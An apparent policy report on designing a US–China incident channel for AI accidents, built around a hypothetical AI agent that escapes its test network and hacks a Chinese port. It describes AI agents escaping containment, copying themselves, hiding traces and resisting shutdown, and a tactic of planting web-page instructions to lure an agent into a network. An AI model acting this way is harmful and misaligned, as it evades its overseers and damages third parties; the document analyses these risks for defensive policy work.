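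The AI desk could go in the State Department's existing National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where the same officers would handle AI and missile notices on the same shift. The centre was still running around the clock in December 2024 and covering international cyber incidents, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024). It would need Chinese speakers, though. Chinese is not among the six working languages listed on the State Department's 2020 web page *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. By 2023 the centre was testing machine translation in case it didn't have enough people to cover new languages day and night.

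Gottemoeller once oversaw American arms control at the State Department, so she is not a neutral judge, but she and Zhukov concede that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental escalation. Message counts show that the staff are working, but not whether the centres make the world safer. Traffic also depends on the treaties. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, American officials expected Russian notices to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, but the two-hourly tests continued, so each side still knew that the other end was staffed.

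### The Norwegian rocket

In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket after notifying the Russian foreign ministry through the established procedure. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry, and the crews at Russia's early-warning radars did not know what they were looking at. President Boris Yeltsin put the country's nuclear forces on high alert. He and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" that would let them order a strike.

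Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. Even if it was not that close, it is a worrying precedent for anyone designing a notification channel. The sender gave the right government truthful notice in good time, but the notification failed at the last step, between one Russian ministry and another.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it is fair to assume that the notice would have got through if Norway had sent it to Russia's risk reduction centre, which was inside the defence ministry. That seems likely but not certain, because somebody would still have had to phone the radar crews on duty.

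In the port case, the port's investigators and whoever in Beijing is planning a response are in the position of the radar crews. A notice that reaches only a foreign ministry desk helps neither of them. So each government should decide in advance whom its duty officer must phone. Koh and Elmgren have good reasons for wanting a civilian host, but the list has to include the military and the intelligence services, because the people most likely to retaliate by mistake mostly work outside the host organization.

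An insincere counterpart could ignore a notice and then claim that it got lost between ministries. The claim would be hard to disprove because notices do get lost. A duty officer's acknowledgement would at least show that the notice had arrived, though not who read it.

### Who knows and who decides

Xiao's "expertise-authority gap" is mainly between companies and governments. The Asia Society paper uses the same phrase for a gap inside each government. The officials who can test AI models generally have no power to issue orders, and the agencies with that power mostly can't test models.

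The 2024 Geneva talks are the usual example, but people disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander think American technical experts met Chinese political officials. The Asia Society paper describes the Americans as generalists too, from diplomatic and National Security Council posts, without the skills or authority to deal with frontier models. The attendance lists don't fully support either account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department as the American leaders, with Commerce Department officials also present. Both leaders worked on technology, but in policy rather than testing.

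The Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. China may well have had specialists in the room, because the CAC and the science ministry attended in support, so the problem was more likely that the person in charge was responsible for relations with America.

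A mismatch between the agencies at each end matters less for an incident line than for a negotiation. The US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres have worked together since 1988, even though one is in a foreign ministry and the other in a defence ministry. The two ends of an AI channel can likewise be different kinds of agency, as long as they can do the same jobs.

### Candidates in Washington

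Koh and Elmgren suggest pairing **the State Department with CAISI**. State has the watch centre and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which they expect to deal with AI models that are good at hacking. CAISI has the contacts at the labs, but its standing in Washington is weak. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations. Technical support staff need to be able to give unwelcome opinions, and CAISI's may hesitate after seeing their boss removed. Beijing might also distrust CAISI because it assesses Chinese models for the US government.

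**The Treasury** has access to the president but has traditionally had little to do with AI. Bessent led the 2026 talks and can call Trump directly for a decision, but the Asia Society paper predicts that his small staff will struggle just to coordinate the other agencies. A channel that depends on Bessent might also end when he leaves office, as the Geneva talks did after the change of president in 2025.

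**The White House** has a Situation Room staffed around the clock and is the quickest route to the president. Its Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June executive order and has been trying to become the lead agency on frontier models. The office coordinates network defence, so it would understand the port's side of the incident better than the agent's. White House staff also change with each president, which is when an administration most needs people who know how the line works.

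**The military and the National Security Agency (NSA)** probably have the most skill and the best overnight staffing. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has more weight in Washington than any of the other agencies competing for frontier AI, according to the Asia Society paper. But its director also commands the military's hacking forces. If the NSA sent the American notice about the port, the organisation telling Beijing it was an accident would be the one most likely to have done it on purpose.

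Ideally, State would run the desk, with CAISI staff on call and a direct line to the military. The Treasury secretary could continue to manage the political side of the relationship with Beijing. Some incidents would need other specialists. For example, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, and could assess a notice that a model had helped someone work towards a nuclear weapon.

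### Candidates in Beijing

In May, the United States was still waiting for China to choose a counterpart for the AI talks, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. Chinese Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had been involved in setting up a channel. By September, He Lifeng was leading the Chinese side.

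He Lifeng's economic team has the same strengths and weaknesses as the Treasury. As a member of the Politburo, he can take a message to Xi. But other leaders oversee science policy, industry and the cyberspace regulators, so he can't simply order the Cyberspace Administration of China to call a port in the middle of the night. The Asia Society paper warns more generally that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

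China's foreign ministry is the natural partner for the State Department. It already handles AI with other governments, and the head of its arms control department co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. But it depends on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua University, and it doesn't have the rank or the budget to direct other ministries. Notices sent to a foreign ministry can also fail to reach the people who need them. In 1995, Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry of a rocket launch, but the notice didn't reach Russia's radar operators.

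The CAC looks like the strongest host. Under the reporting rules, it already receives reports of serious network incidents within hours, so the port's report and the American notice would go to the same organisation. It oversees security assessments of AI models and works with China's computer emergency response team. It also answers to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role, so its warnings are likely to reach China's top leaders quickly. Koh and Elmgren suggest the CAC as an alternative lead host for similar reasons.

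American officials would have objections to the CAC. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, and the agency controls what Chinese people may read online. A notice would give it details of an American company's failure that it could pass to the state media. Koh and Elmgren propose that the CAC take part under its state name rather than its Party name. This would help with protocol but wouldn't change who reads the notice.

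The Ministry of State Security understands hacking, but it is China's main civilian intelligence service, so the objection to the NSA applies to it too. The police ministry would receive the port's report and has real powers, but it would treat the incident as a crime to solve. The army has its own system for tracking AI and passing assessments upward. None should run the line, but all three probably need to be on the duty officer's phone list.

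Beijing has no exact equivalent of CAISI for technical support. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented in February 2025, is a network of institutes. The association does not test models, but several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's trade blacklist, so American officials would find it awkward to deal with. The CAC would probably have to choose one or two institutes and pay them to keep somebody on call.

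Beijing may find it easier to staff a channel than to give that staff the authority to send notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant oversight from above. If so, a duty officer at the Cyberspace Administration of China might have to ask permission even to confirm that a notice had arrived. China does have some relevant experience, because it already exchanges missile launch notices and border-force data with Russia. In Washington, lawyers and classification officers can delay a message just as much as Party oversight can in Beijing.

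Good staff make a channel faster and clearer, but they cannot guarantee that their government's messages are true. A government that wanted to send a false accident claim could give its duty officer the false version, and the officer would pass it on in good faith.

### From the alarm to the reply

Suppose the port incident happens on a Friday in December. At 2 p.m. in Washington, 3 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, an engineer at the American company sees that the agent has escaped and shuts it down. The company is willing to report the escape straight away. The minutes below are invented, but they are reasonable guesses for each step.

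| Step | Well-staffed line | Badly staffed line |
|---|---|---|
| Company reaches an official at CAISI | 30 | 180 |
| CAISI checks the facts and drafts the notice | 30 | 120 |
| Washington approves the notice | 10 | 1,200 |
| Notice goes out and somebody in Beijing opens it | 5 | 1,740 |
| Beijing translates it | 15 | 120 |
| Notice reaches a specialist at the CAC | 10 | 360 |
| Specialist reaches the port and compares the addresses with its logs | 60 | 1,020 |
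| Beijing approves and sends a reply | 20 | 1,380 |
| **Total** | **180 (3 hours)** | **6,120 (4 days and 6 hours)** |

If the line is well staffed, the company has a night number for CAISI, a single official can approve the notice, and the duty officer in Beijing reads English and knows whom to phone. The reply goes out at 6 a.m. on Saturday, Beijing time. It might say only that the addresses match and the port has blocked them, but that would be enough for both governments to calm down.

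On the badly staffed line, the company's lawyers spend three hours looking for someone to call. The draft notification circulates among the Commerce Department, State, the White House and the intelligence agencies until Saturday afternoon, then waits in a foreign ministry mailbox in Beijing until 9 a.m. Monday. The ministry translates it and sends an official letter to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC reaches the port on Tuesday morning, and a senior leader approves the reply in time for Wednesday. The military's existing phone line would not help because it requires 48 hours' notice.

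Approvals in the two capitals take 2,580 minutes and the unopened mailbox adds another 1,740, together about 70% of the total. Hardly any of the extra time is spent understanding the incident, and comparing the addresses takes about an hour on either line. Agreeing in advance on what the duty officers may send would save more time than better translators or more engineers, and it would cost almost nothing.

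It also matters which end is badly staffed. If only Washington is well staffed, the notice reaches Beijing 75 minutes after the alarm, waits until Monday like the other notice, and gets its reply at the same time on Wednesday. If only Beijing is well staffed, the reply comes about 27 hours after the alarm. The weekend exaggerates the difference, since on a weekday the mailbox would delay the notice by a few hours instead of two days. Still, a government that wants its notices read in time should care more about the other side's night shift than its own, and could reasonably require the other side to have one before opening the line.

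Bad staffing could also help a government hide a deliberate delay. It could withhold notice until an operation was over and blame legal review or weekend staffing, and if the line was always slow, the other side would have no way to tell the difference.

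## What a notice reveals to the other side

Chinese investigators would read the American notice in the port case to find out which addresses to block. Intelligence officers could use the same notice to learn how well the agent hacks, how long the company took to detect its escape, and which software it got in through. An insincere counterpart might join the channel mainly to gather this intelligence, and a sincere one would probably gather some of it anyway.

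American politicians raised this fear early. When Semafor asked senators in May about the planned AI talks, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought they would probably "involve intellectual property theft". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the talks but wanted details, and the Republican James Lankford supported them. In April the White House had accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models through distillation and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), according to the OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* (2026).

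Beijing worries about American spying on its infrastructure. In March it responded to reports that the Pentagon was exploring partnerships with AI companies to build tools for automated reconnaissance of China's critical infrastructure, and possibly for attacks on it. It expressed strong concern and promised protective measures, according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026). Kimmel writes that Beijing may also see American proposals for AI deals as a covert way to contain China's rise. An official who holds that view would probably suspect that the questions on an incident form are meant to gather intelligence.

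*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could speed up the development of dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival openings to do harm. A short incident notice is unlikely to teach anyone to build a better model, so the last two risks matter most here.

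### Ways to collect intelligence through the channel

The other side can work out a model's abilities from what went wrong. An agent that got from the port's login page to full control in half an hour is better at hacking than one that took three days. A notice adds little for released models, because American companies publish test results. For an unreleased model, it might be the first sign of its abilities outside the company. Chinese companies reveal less through notices, since many publish their models' weights and American engineers can run the tests themselves.

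Incidents involving weapons are more delicate. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing whether a model could help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon involves sensitive national security information. A notice that described exactly which step the model had helped with would reveal which step is hard.

An unpatched software flaw is even more valuable to the other side. A full notice about the Hugging Face break-in would have revealed to Beijing the flaw that OpenAI's models used, before anyone could fix it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and many Western analysts suspect that China's intelligence services see them too. Washington has its own process for deciding which flaws its agencies may keep secret and use. Neither government could be confident that the other would use a reported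 flaw only to patch its own systems.

A notice also reveals that the sender detected the incident. After a year of notices, Beijing would have a fair idea of which escapes American companies catch, and could guess at the ones they miss. An intelligence service could also test detection by planting instructions on a web page to lure an American agent into a Chinese network, then timing the notice. If none came, the service would have learned of a probable gap in American detection, which is more useful than knowing the response time.

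Follow-up questions are hard to guard against because honest investigators ask the same ones. Beijing might ask which model it was, whether the company had switched off its safeguards, and whether the agent could have got into a power station the same way. The port's investigators would have good reasons to ask all three. A refusal can also reveal information. If CAISI's staff say "no" whenever that is the truth and decline to comment otherwise, Beijing can read each refusal as a yes. They need a list of questions that they never answer, even when the answer would be harmless. The review that Godek and Elmgren propose after each incident would be the obvious place to press such questions, because no emergency would cut the meeting short.

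The people who staff the line know far more than any notice contains. An intelligence service that had their names could befriend them at conferences, offer them consulting work or break into their phones. Visits like those between American and Russian watch officers in 2004 would make the line work better but also let each side study the other's staff. Xiao worries that researchers who join technical talks in good faith could later find travel or academic exchanges harder. Strict security rules on contacts with the other side could cause this.

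### A loose notice, field by field

Suppose CAISI's first draft in the port case has seven fields and reads like this. The details are invented.

Suppose a US company's AI agent breaks into a port near Shanghai, and the US sends China a notice with the following details. The agent left its test network at 07:40 UTC on Friday, and the company's monitoring flagged its traffic at 18:52. The agent is an unreleased model that the company plans to launch in the spring, and it was running with its hacking safeguards switched off. It found an unknown flaw in the port's remote-login software, gained full control in 35 minutes, and copied 212 passwords and the scheduling files. The flaw has no fix, and the agent's notes list 61 other Chinese ports and rail yards that use the same software. The company stopped the agent at 19:00 by cancelling its cloud accounts, and the company's logs cover about 70%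 of the machines the agent used. The US asks for the port's complete logs and an explanation of how its staff spotted the intrusion, and gives the name, mobile number and email address of the engineer who runs the company's hacking tests.

An honest official in a hurry might well send this. Everything in it is true, and most of it looks helpful.

**Time.** The port's investigators need to know when the agent entered the port's network, say 11:00, so that they can find it in their logs. The draft leaves this time out, and the two times it does give tell Beijing that the agent was loose for more than eleven hours before the company's monitoring caught it. A safer notice would give only the time of entry. It still couldn't hide that the company took at least eight hours to stop the agent, because the port can see in its own logs that the traffic began at 11:00 and stopped at 19:00.

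**Type of system.** Beijing needs to know that this was an AI agent and that nobody sent it to the port. It does not need the launch date, which is a commercial secret, or the state of the safeguards, which could reveal how the company tests its models. The undated memo *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* proposes including a model card in every report. The card is usually already public for a released model, but for an unreleased one it would reveal far more than the port could use. "An AI agent that an American company was testing" is enough for the first evening. The notice can also leave out the company's name, although Beijing may guess it from the addresses.

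**Effect.** The port needs the names of the stolen accounts and the addresses the agent worked from so that it knows what to reset. The draft omits both and instead gives the number of passwords and the 35 minutes, which are mainly useful to someone measuring the model. A notice that reveals less about the model can therefore be longer.

The systems-at-risk field does the most damage in both directions. If Washington mentions the flaw, it gives Beijing a way into every site that runs the software, including American ones. If it lists the 61 sites, it reveals that an American company has a map of vulnerable Chinese ports and rail yards, which is close to what Beijing complained about in March. Still, the 61 sites are in danger and Beijing could protect them. The notice could instead warn that the agent may have reached other networks from the same addresses, and leave the flaw to a later message.

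**Containment.** The port needs to know whether the agent is still running and whether it may have left copies behind. It does not need to know how to stop it, and the 70% figure reveals how much the company cannot see. A short set of fixed answers would work better: running, stopped, or stopped with copies possible. Both governments would have to agree in advance on what each answer means.

A request for help shows what the sender cannot do alone. Asking a Chinese port to give the American government its complete logs and explain how it detects intruders would also look like spying. The port could safely block the addresses it was sent and say whether they match its logs, without handing the logs over. Some help needs no request. Xiao writes that responders used an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai to help contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face.

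Beijing needs a contact who will answer at night. Naming an engineer would give Beijing a target for recruitment, and an engineer has no authority to speak for the government. A duty desk with a case number is also reachable at night, though the officer there will have to get answers from others.

With those changes the notice might read:

In an example notice, the other side learns that an AI agent that an American company was testing entered a network in China at 11:00 UTC on Friday, though nobody had instructed it to. The notice includes the four addresses the agent worked from and the list of port accounts it used. The agent copied passwords and scheduling files, but the company has found no changes to schedules or equipment. One port near Shanghai is at risk, and the agent may have reached other networks from the same addresses. The agent was stopped at 19:00 UTC, but copies may exist.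 The notice also includes a request to block the four addresses, keep the logs, and reply whether the addresses match. The contact is the duty desk, under case number 7, and the next message is due by 08:00 UTC on Saturday.

Beijing would still learn that an American company tests agents that can break into a port, which it presumably knew already.

A cautious lawyer could cut this notice further, to something like "An American AI system has affected a foreign network and is now under control." That would be nearly useless, because Beijing could not connect it to the port, and it could refer to any unexplained intrusion that week. A notice has to contain at least one time and one address that the receiver can look up. Such vague wording also suits a government that is lying about the cause, because investigators could never prove the notice false.

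### Safeguards and what they cost

The sender controls its own wording. The other safeguards need rules that both governments accept, and several depend on the receiver keeping its word.

**Equal fields.** Koh and Elmgren say that the channel should give neither side an asymmetric advantage, and the simplest way to start is for both to fill in the same form. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, applied the same principle. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the members agreed on the types of sensor and their resolution, and how the country being overflown could inspect the plane or supply its own. Using the same form would not make disclosure equal, though, because China's open models leave Beijing with less to give away. Agreeing on sensors also did not keep the United States and Russia in Open Skies, which they left in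 2020 and 2021.

Washington could leave the flaw out of the first notice and send the details once the software's maker has released an update. This would leave the 61 other sites exposed for several more days. Washington could suggest a stopgap, such as turning off remote login, but a Chinese specialist would then know roughly where to look, and AI models are now good at finding flaws once they have a hint. The port's own logs may also contain enough traces to reconstruct the break-in, in which case the delay would mainly keep the flaw from sites the agent never reached. If criminals are already using the flaw, sending the details at once is probably better. If only the test agent has used it, a few days' wait seems right, with a date for sending the details in the first notice so that the delay doesn't look like a trick.

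The two sides could rule out questions about a model's weights, training data, design and test scores. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly want to keep access to American models out of the talks, and the companies would insist on something like this ban. Semafor, citing The New York Times, noted that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. The ban would do the most harm in a loss-of-control incident. If the agent were still running, Beijing would need to know whether it copies itself, whether it hides its traces, and how it responds to attempts to shut it down. The rule should therefore allow questions about how a system behaves and exclude questions about how the company built it. The distinction will sometimes be unclear, but a duty officer could apply it.

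**Separation from the intelligence services.** Each government could promise not to pass notices to its intelligence services, but neither could check that the other kept its promise. The duty officer also has to contact the intelligence services so that they don't mistake an accident for an attack. The officer could give them only the addresses, the times and the containment status. Officials should still write every notice assuming that the other side's intelligence services will read all of it.

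The Frontier Model Forum (2026) acknowledges in an issue brief that cybersecurity specialists have more practice at this than anyone in AI. Companies routinely share attackers' addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files without explaining how they got them, and the tight notice follows the same practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests three further methods for sharing AI incidents without exposing proprietary information: anonymising the details, combining many cases into totals, and limiting who may see them. Totals would suit routine exchange, such as a quarterly count of escapes, but would not help a port with an intruder in its network. Limits on access work among what the agenda calls "trusted peers", which Washington and Beijing are not. The agenda also warns that participants need to see some value if they are to keep sharing, so officials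 who cut every notice to the minimum could end up with a safe channel that nobody reads.

Research on confidence-building measures, the steps rival governments take to make their behaviour more predictable, offers another way to limit leaks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab, where participants put crisis hotlines and incident sharing at the top of their list. They observed that governments resist agreements requiring much openness about their capabilities, but argued that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can share safety research while keeping performance research private.

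A notice can describe a repair without revealing a capability. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. An American company could similarly explain which setting had left its test machines connected to the internet. The incident itself is harder to describe without revealing a capability. In the port case the safety failure is that an agent hacked a port, and any description of that also describes what the agent can do.

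### Leakage in both directions

Some former American officials see the leaks as a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. According to Chow, she told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue lets Washington see where Chinese AI is heading and what has succeeded or failed. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

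Chu's point about meetings also applies to notices. If Beijing reported a runaway Chinese agent in the Ohio water utility, Washington would learn that a particular kind of system had failed, how quickly the news reached the CAC, and which agency had the authority to send the message. The last two are hard to learn from outside, unlike the abilities of China's open models. The speed of Beijing's reply to an American notice would also show how well its ministries work together at night.

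But Chu was speaking about dialogue in general, and the exchange would be less balanced if one side held back. Kimmel reports that critics of Beijing expect it to give up very little in direct talks. Washington would also probably send more notices than it received, though Chinese officials could answer that the United States has more to gain from each notice it receives, because Chinese companies say less in public about their accidents. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities can only have made Chinese officials more cautious. If both governments put as little as possible in their notices, neither will collect much intelligence, and the port will still not know which addresses to block.

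The information a notice reveals varies a lot in how long it stays useful to the other side. Anthropic published its July cases itself, so a notice would have given Beijing only a head start on facts that soon became public. Reaction times and staff names stay useful for longer, but fixed wording and a shared duty desk limit what the other side can collect. Details of an unpatched flaw lose most of their value once the fix is out, but a government that received them a few days earlier could use them at once. The strictest rule should therefore cover unpatched flaws, and officials can be more open about the rest.

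## Telling a real accident from a false claim of one

The port's logs can confirm most of the American notice, but not its statement that nobody had instructed the agent to enter the port. Beijing cares most about that statement because whether it is true determines whether the entry was an accident or an attack.

A few hours of doubt could help an attacker a lot. Suppose the agent was really copying files for an intelligence service. With a notice reading "stopped, copies possible", the sender could explain away any copy of the agent the port's staff found still running on Saturday, and some Chinese ministries would argue for waiting. The sender could blame a malfunction, or criminals who had downloaded a model. It could also admit a real accident but lie about whose it was, for example by passing off a military agent as a company's.

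### Why AI makes the lie easier

Governments were disguising their hacking as the work of criminals long before AI agents existed. In June 2017, malware that researchers named NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore victims' files. Eight months later, the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military, and Moscow denied it. A ransom note was about the best disguise available then, since Russian officials could not plausibly have claimed that the software chose Ukraine on its own.

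An official could now make that kind of claim about an AI agent, and many people would believe it. In the laboratory break-ins of 2026, agents attacked real companies that nobody had chosen as targets, and the developers published enough detail for anyone to make up a similar story.

A government could also stage an incident and call it an accident. An intelligence service could give an agent a hacking exercise, leave the test machines connected to the internet and name the fictional target after a real Chinese company. In one of Anthropic's cases, this combination happened by mistake. The logs would look the same either way, and the engineers who ran the exercise could honestly say that nobody had told the agent to attack the company, so the only evidence of intent might be what the person who chose the name remembers.

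Open-weight models make it easier for a government to claim that somebody else caused an incident, because the developer cannot see who is running a downloaded copy. Investigators who find that an open Chinese model was used therefore learn very little about whether Beijing was responsible. American intelligence officers who wanted to hide their role would do better to use a downloaded Chinese model than an American one, and Chinese officers can truthfully say that any open Chinese model is available worldwide.

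Agents may also leave fewer of the clues that investigators rely on, such as regular working hours, typing mistakes and language settings that a human hacker forgot to change. An agent can work through the night and write its notes in any language its operator chooses.

### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska and western Canada and then across the northern United States, including Montana, where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles. American diplomats raised it with the Chinese embassy on 1 February, and the Pentagon announced it publicly the next day. On 3 February the Chinese foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, and that westerly winds had pushed it far off course because it could barely steer. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing,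 and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

Straight after the shoot-down, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused. Five days later the Chinese defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against a civilian airship. Koh and Elmgren list the episode as one in which China left the military phone line unused.

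The State Department later said that the balloon carried antennas able to intercept communications and belonged to a fleet that had flown over more than forty countries. But in June 2023 the Pentagon said that the balloon had not collected intelligence over the United States, and in September General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that high winds had probably blown it off its route. If the State Department and Milley were both right, China falsely described the balloon as civilian but correctly said that it had gone off course.

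American officials who dismissed the whole Chinese statement as a lie would have been wrong about its most important part, whether Beijing had chosen to fly the balloon over missile silos. It is safer to judge each part of a notice separately. Beijing would have been more believable if it had warned Washington on the first day, but it gave its explanation only after Washington asked, about six days after the balloon reached Alaska.

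Chinese officials probably saw the episode differently. Their foreign ministry had explained the balloon's presence and expressed regret, and the Americans shot it down the next day anyway. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that admitting an accident gains nothing, especially if the admission is partly false.

China has also been told that an attack on it was an accident. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said that its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby and had worked from bad maps. The Chinese government never accepted this explanation, although President Bill Clinton apologised, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six more, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the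 building.

The American claim of an accident was hard to believe partly because the Americans were so good at bombing. A government that considers the other side highly competent will struggle to accept that it made a stupid mistake, and the same could easily happen with AI. A Chinese official who regards American labs as the best in the world may find it absurd that one of them forgot to disconnect its test machines from the internet.

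### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and people there began dying. When American officials asked about the deaths the following year, Moscow said that the victims had handled or eaten contaminated meat, some of it sold illegally. Moscow could not admit the leak without revealing a weapons programme that violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which it had joined.

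The meat story was well chosen, because livestock in the region got anthrax and people sometimes caught it from them. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the story in the United States with clinical details, and several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons.

The Soviet security service had seized the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which suggested that victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the outbreak, blamed the military. Meselson then took a team to the city to work out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line. The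 wind had blown that way on Monday 2 April. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published these findings in 1994 in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which counted at least 66 deaths.

The accident at Sverdlovsk was real, but the Soviet Union lied about who had caused it and how. A government whose secret military agent had broken into the port would have the same reason to blame a company's test. The claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak survived for more than a decade because the Soviets held almost all the evidence. Facts that nobody had thought to forge, such as the direction of the wind, eventually disproved it. For an AI incident, the closest equivalents are probably the records that network operators and cloud companies keep for billing, since those companies have no part in the cover story.

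### The warning to Moscow in 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the link between the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow about Russian interference. Obama had already told Vladimir Putin in person in September to stop, and US agencies had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October.

Moscow denied hacking the Democratic Party and suggested several other culprits. The hackers had published the stolen files under the name Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian. In June 2017 Putin suggested that patriotic Russians might have acted on their own. Moscow also denied the allegations in an American indictment of July 2018, which named twelve officers of Russian military intelligence, their units and the accounts they had used.

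Obama later said he saw no further tampering with the election process after he spoke to Putin, although WikiLeaks went on publishing stolen emails until the vote. It is hard to tell whether the October message added anything. It probably reached the right people, but a warning through the centres could not increase the consequences Moscow faced for its denials.

### The French supermarkets

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers broke into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarket sites. They made the equipment defrost continuously and set the target temperature to 50°C, which cost the owners several million euros, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Fires started in at least 15 cases. On 9 November the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards and summoned the Iranian ambassador.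 Iran rejected the charge, according to Al-Monitor's *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran's shadow war* (2026).

France published its evidence the same day in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), written on behalf of five of its defence, intelligence and cybersecurity bodies. They attribute the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of the Guards, on four grounds. The attackers' servers had also scanned industrial equipment in a way the unit has favoured since at least April. The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search tool the unit normally uses, and left traces of Farsi on their servers. A propaganda outlet tied to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.

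A sceptic could dispute each of the four grounds separately. Anyone can use FOFA, a Chinese product, and attackers can plant traces of another language. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their malware look North Korean. The grounds are much stronger together, since a forger would have had to copy several of the unit's habits at once. France still took four weeks to make the case public. The unit also uses invented activist groups, such as CyberAveng3rs and Soldiers of Solomon, to claim responsibility for its attacks, so it can always blame someone else.

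On 12 November, two days after his speech describing the incident channel, Bessent told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that refrigerators in 150 French shops had shut off because of "the Iranians using a Chinese model". International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified this. Yin (2026), in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, quoted Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, who questioned the basis of the claim because Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

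*正听丨污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, gave a fuller reply. It argued that no official French, American, German or Swedish publication on the attacks mentions a Chinese model. The targets were mostly discontinued controllers from the Danish company Danfoss, with management pages open to the internet. A British cybersecurity official had told foreign media that the attackers used known flaws in old devices and did not need advanced AI.

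According to France's CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for taking over industrial controllers since at least June 2024. That makes Bessent's claim look doubtful, though American agencies may know something they have not published, and the attackers could have used an AI model even if they did not need one.

胡 is less convincing on Chinese safety work. The main example is Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that model came out almost two weeks after the attack. The removal cut its score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

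Even if Bessent was right, the Iranians could have downloaded the model without anyone in Beijing knowing. If he had used the channel to ask whether the Chinese government knew anything about it, an honest Chinese official and a dishonest one who had helped the Iranians would both have answered that anybody can download these models and nobody in Beijing can see who runs them.

### Cheap talk

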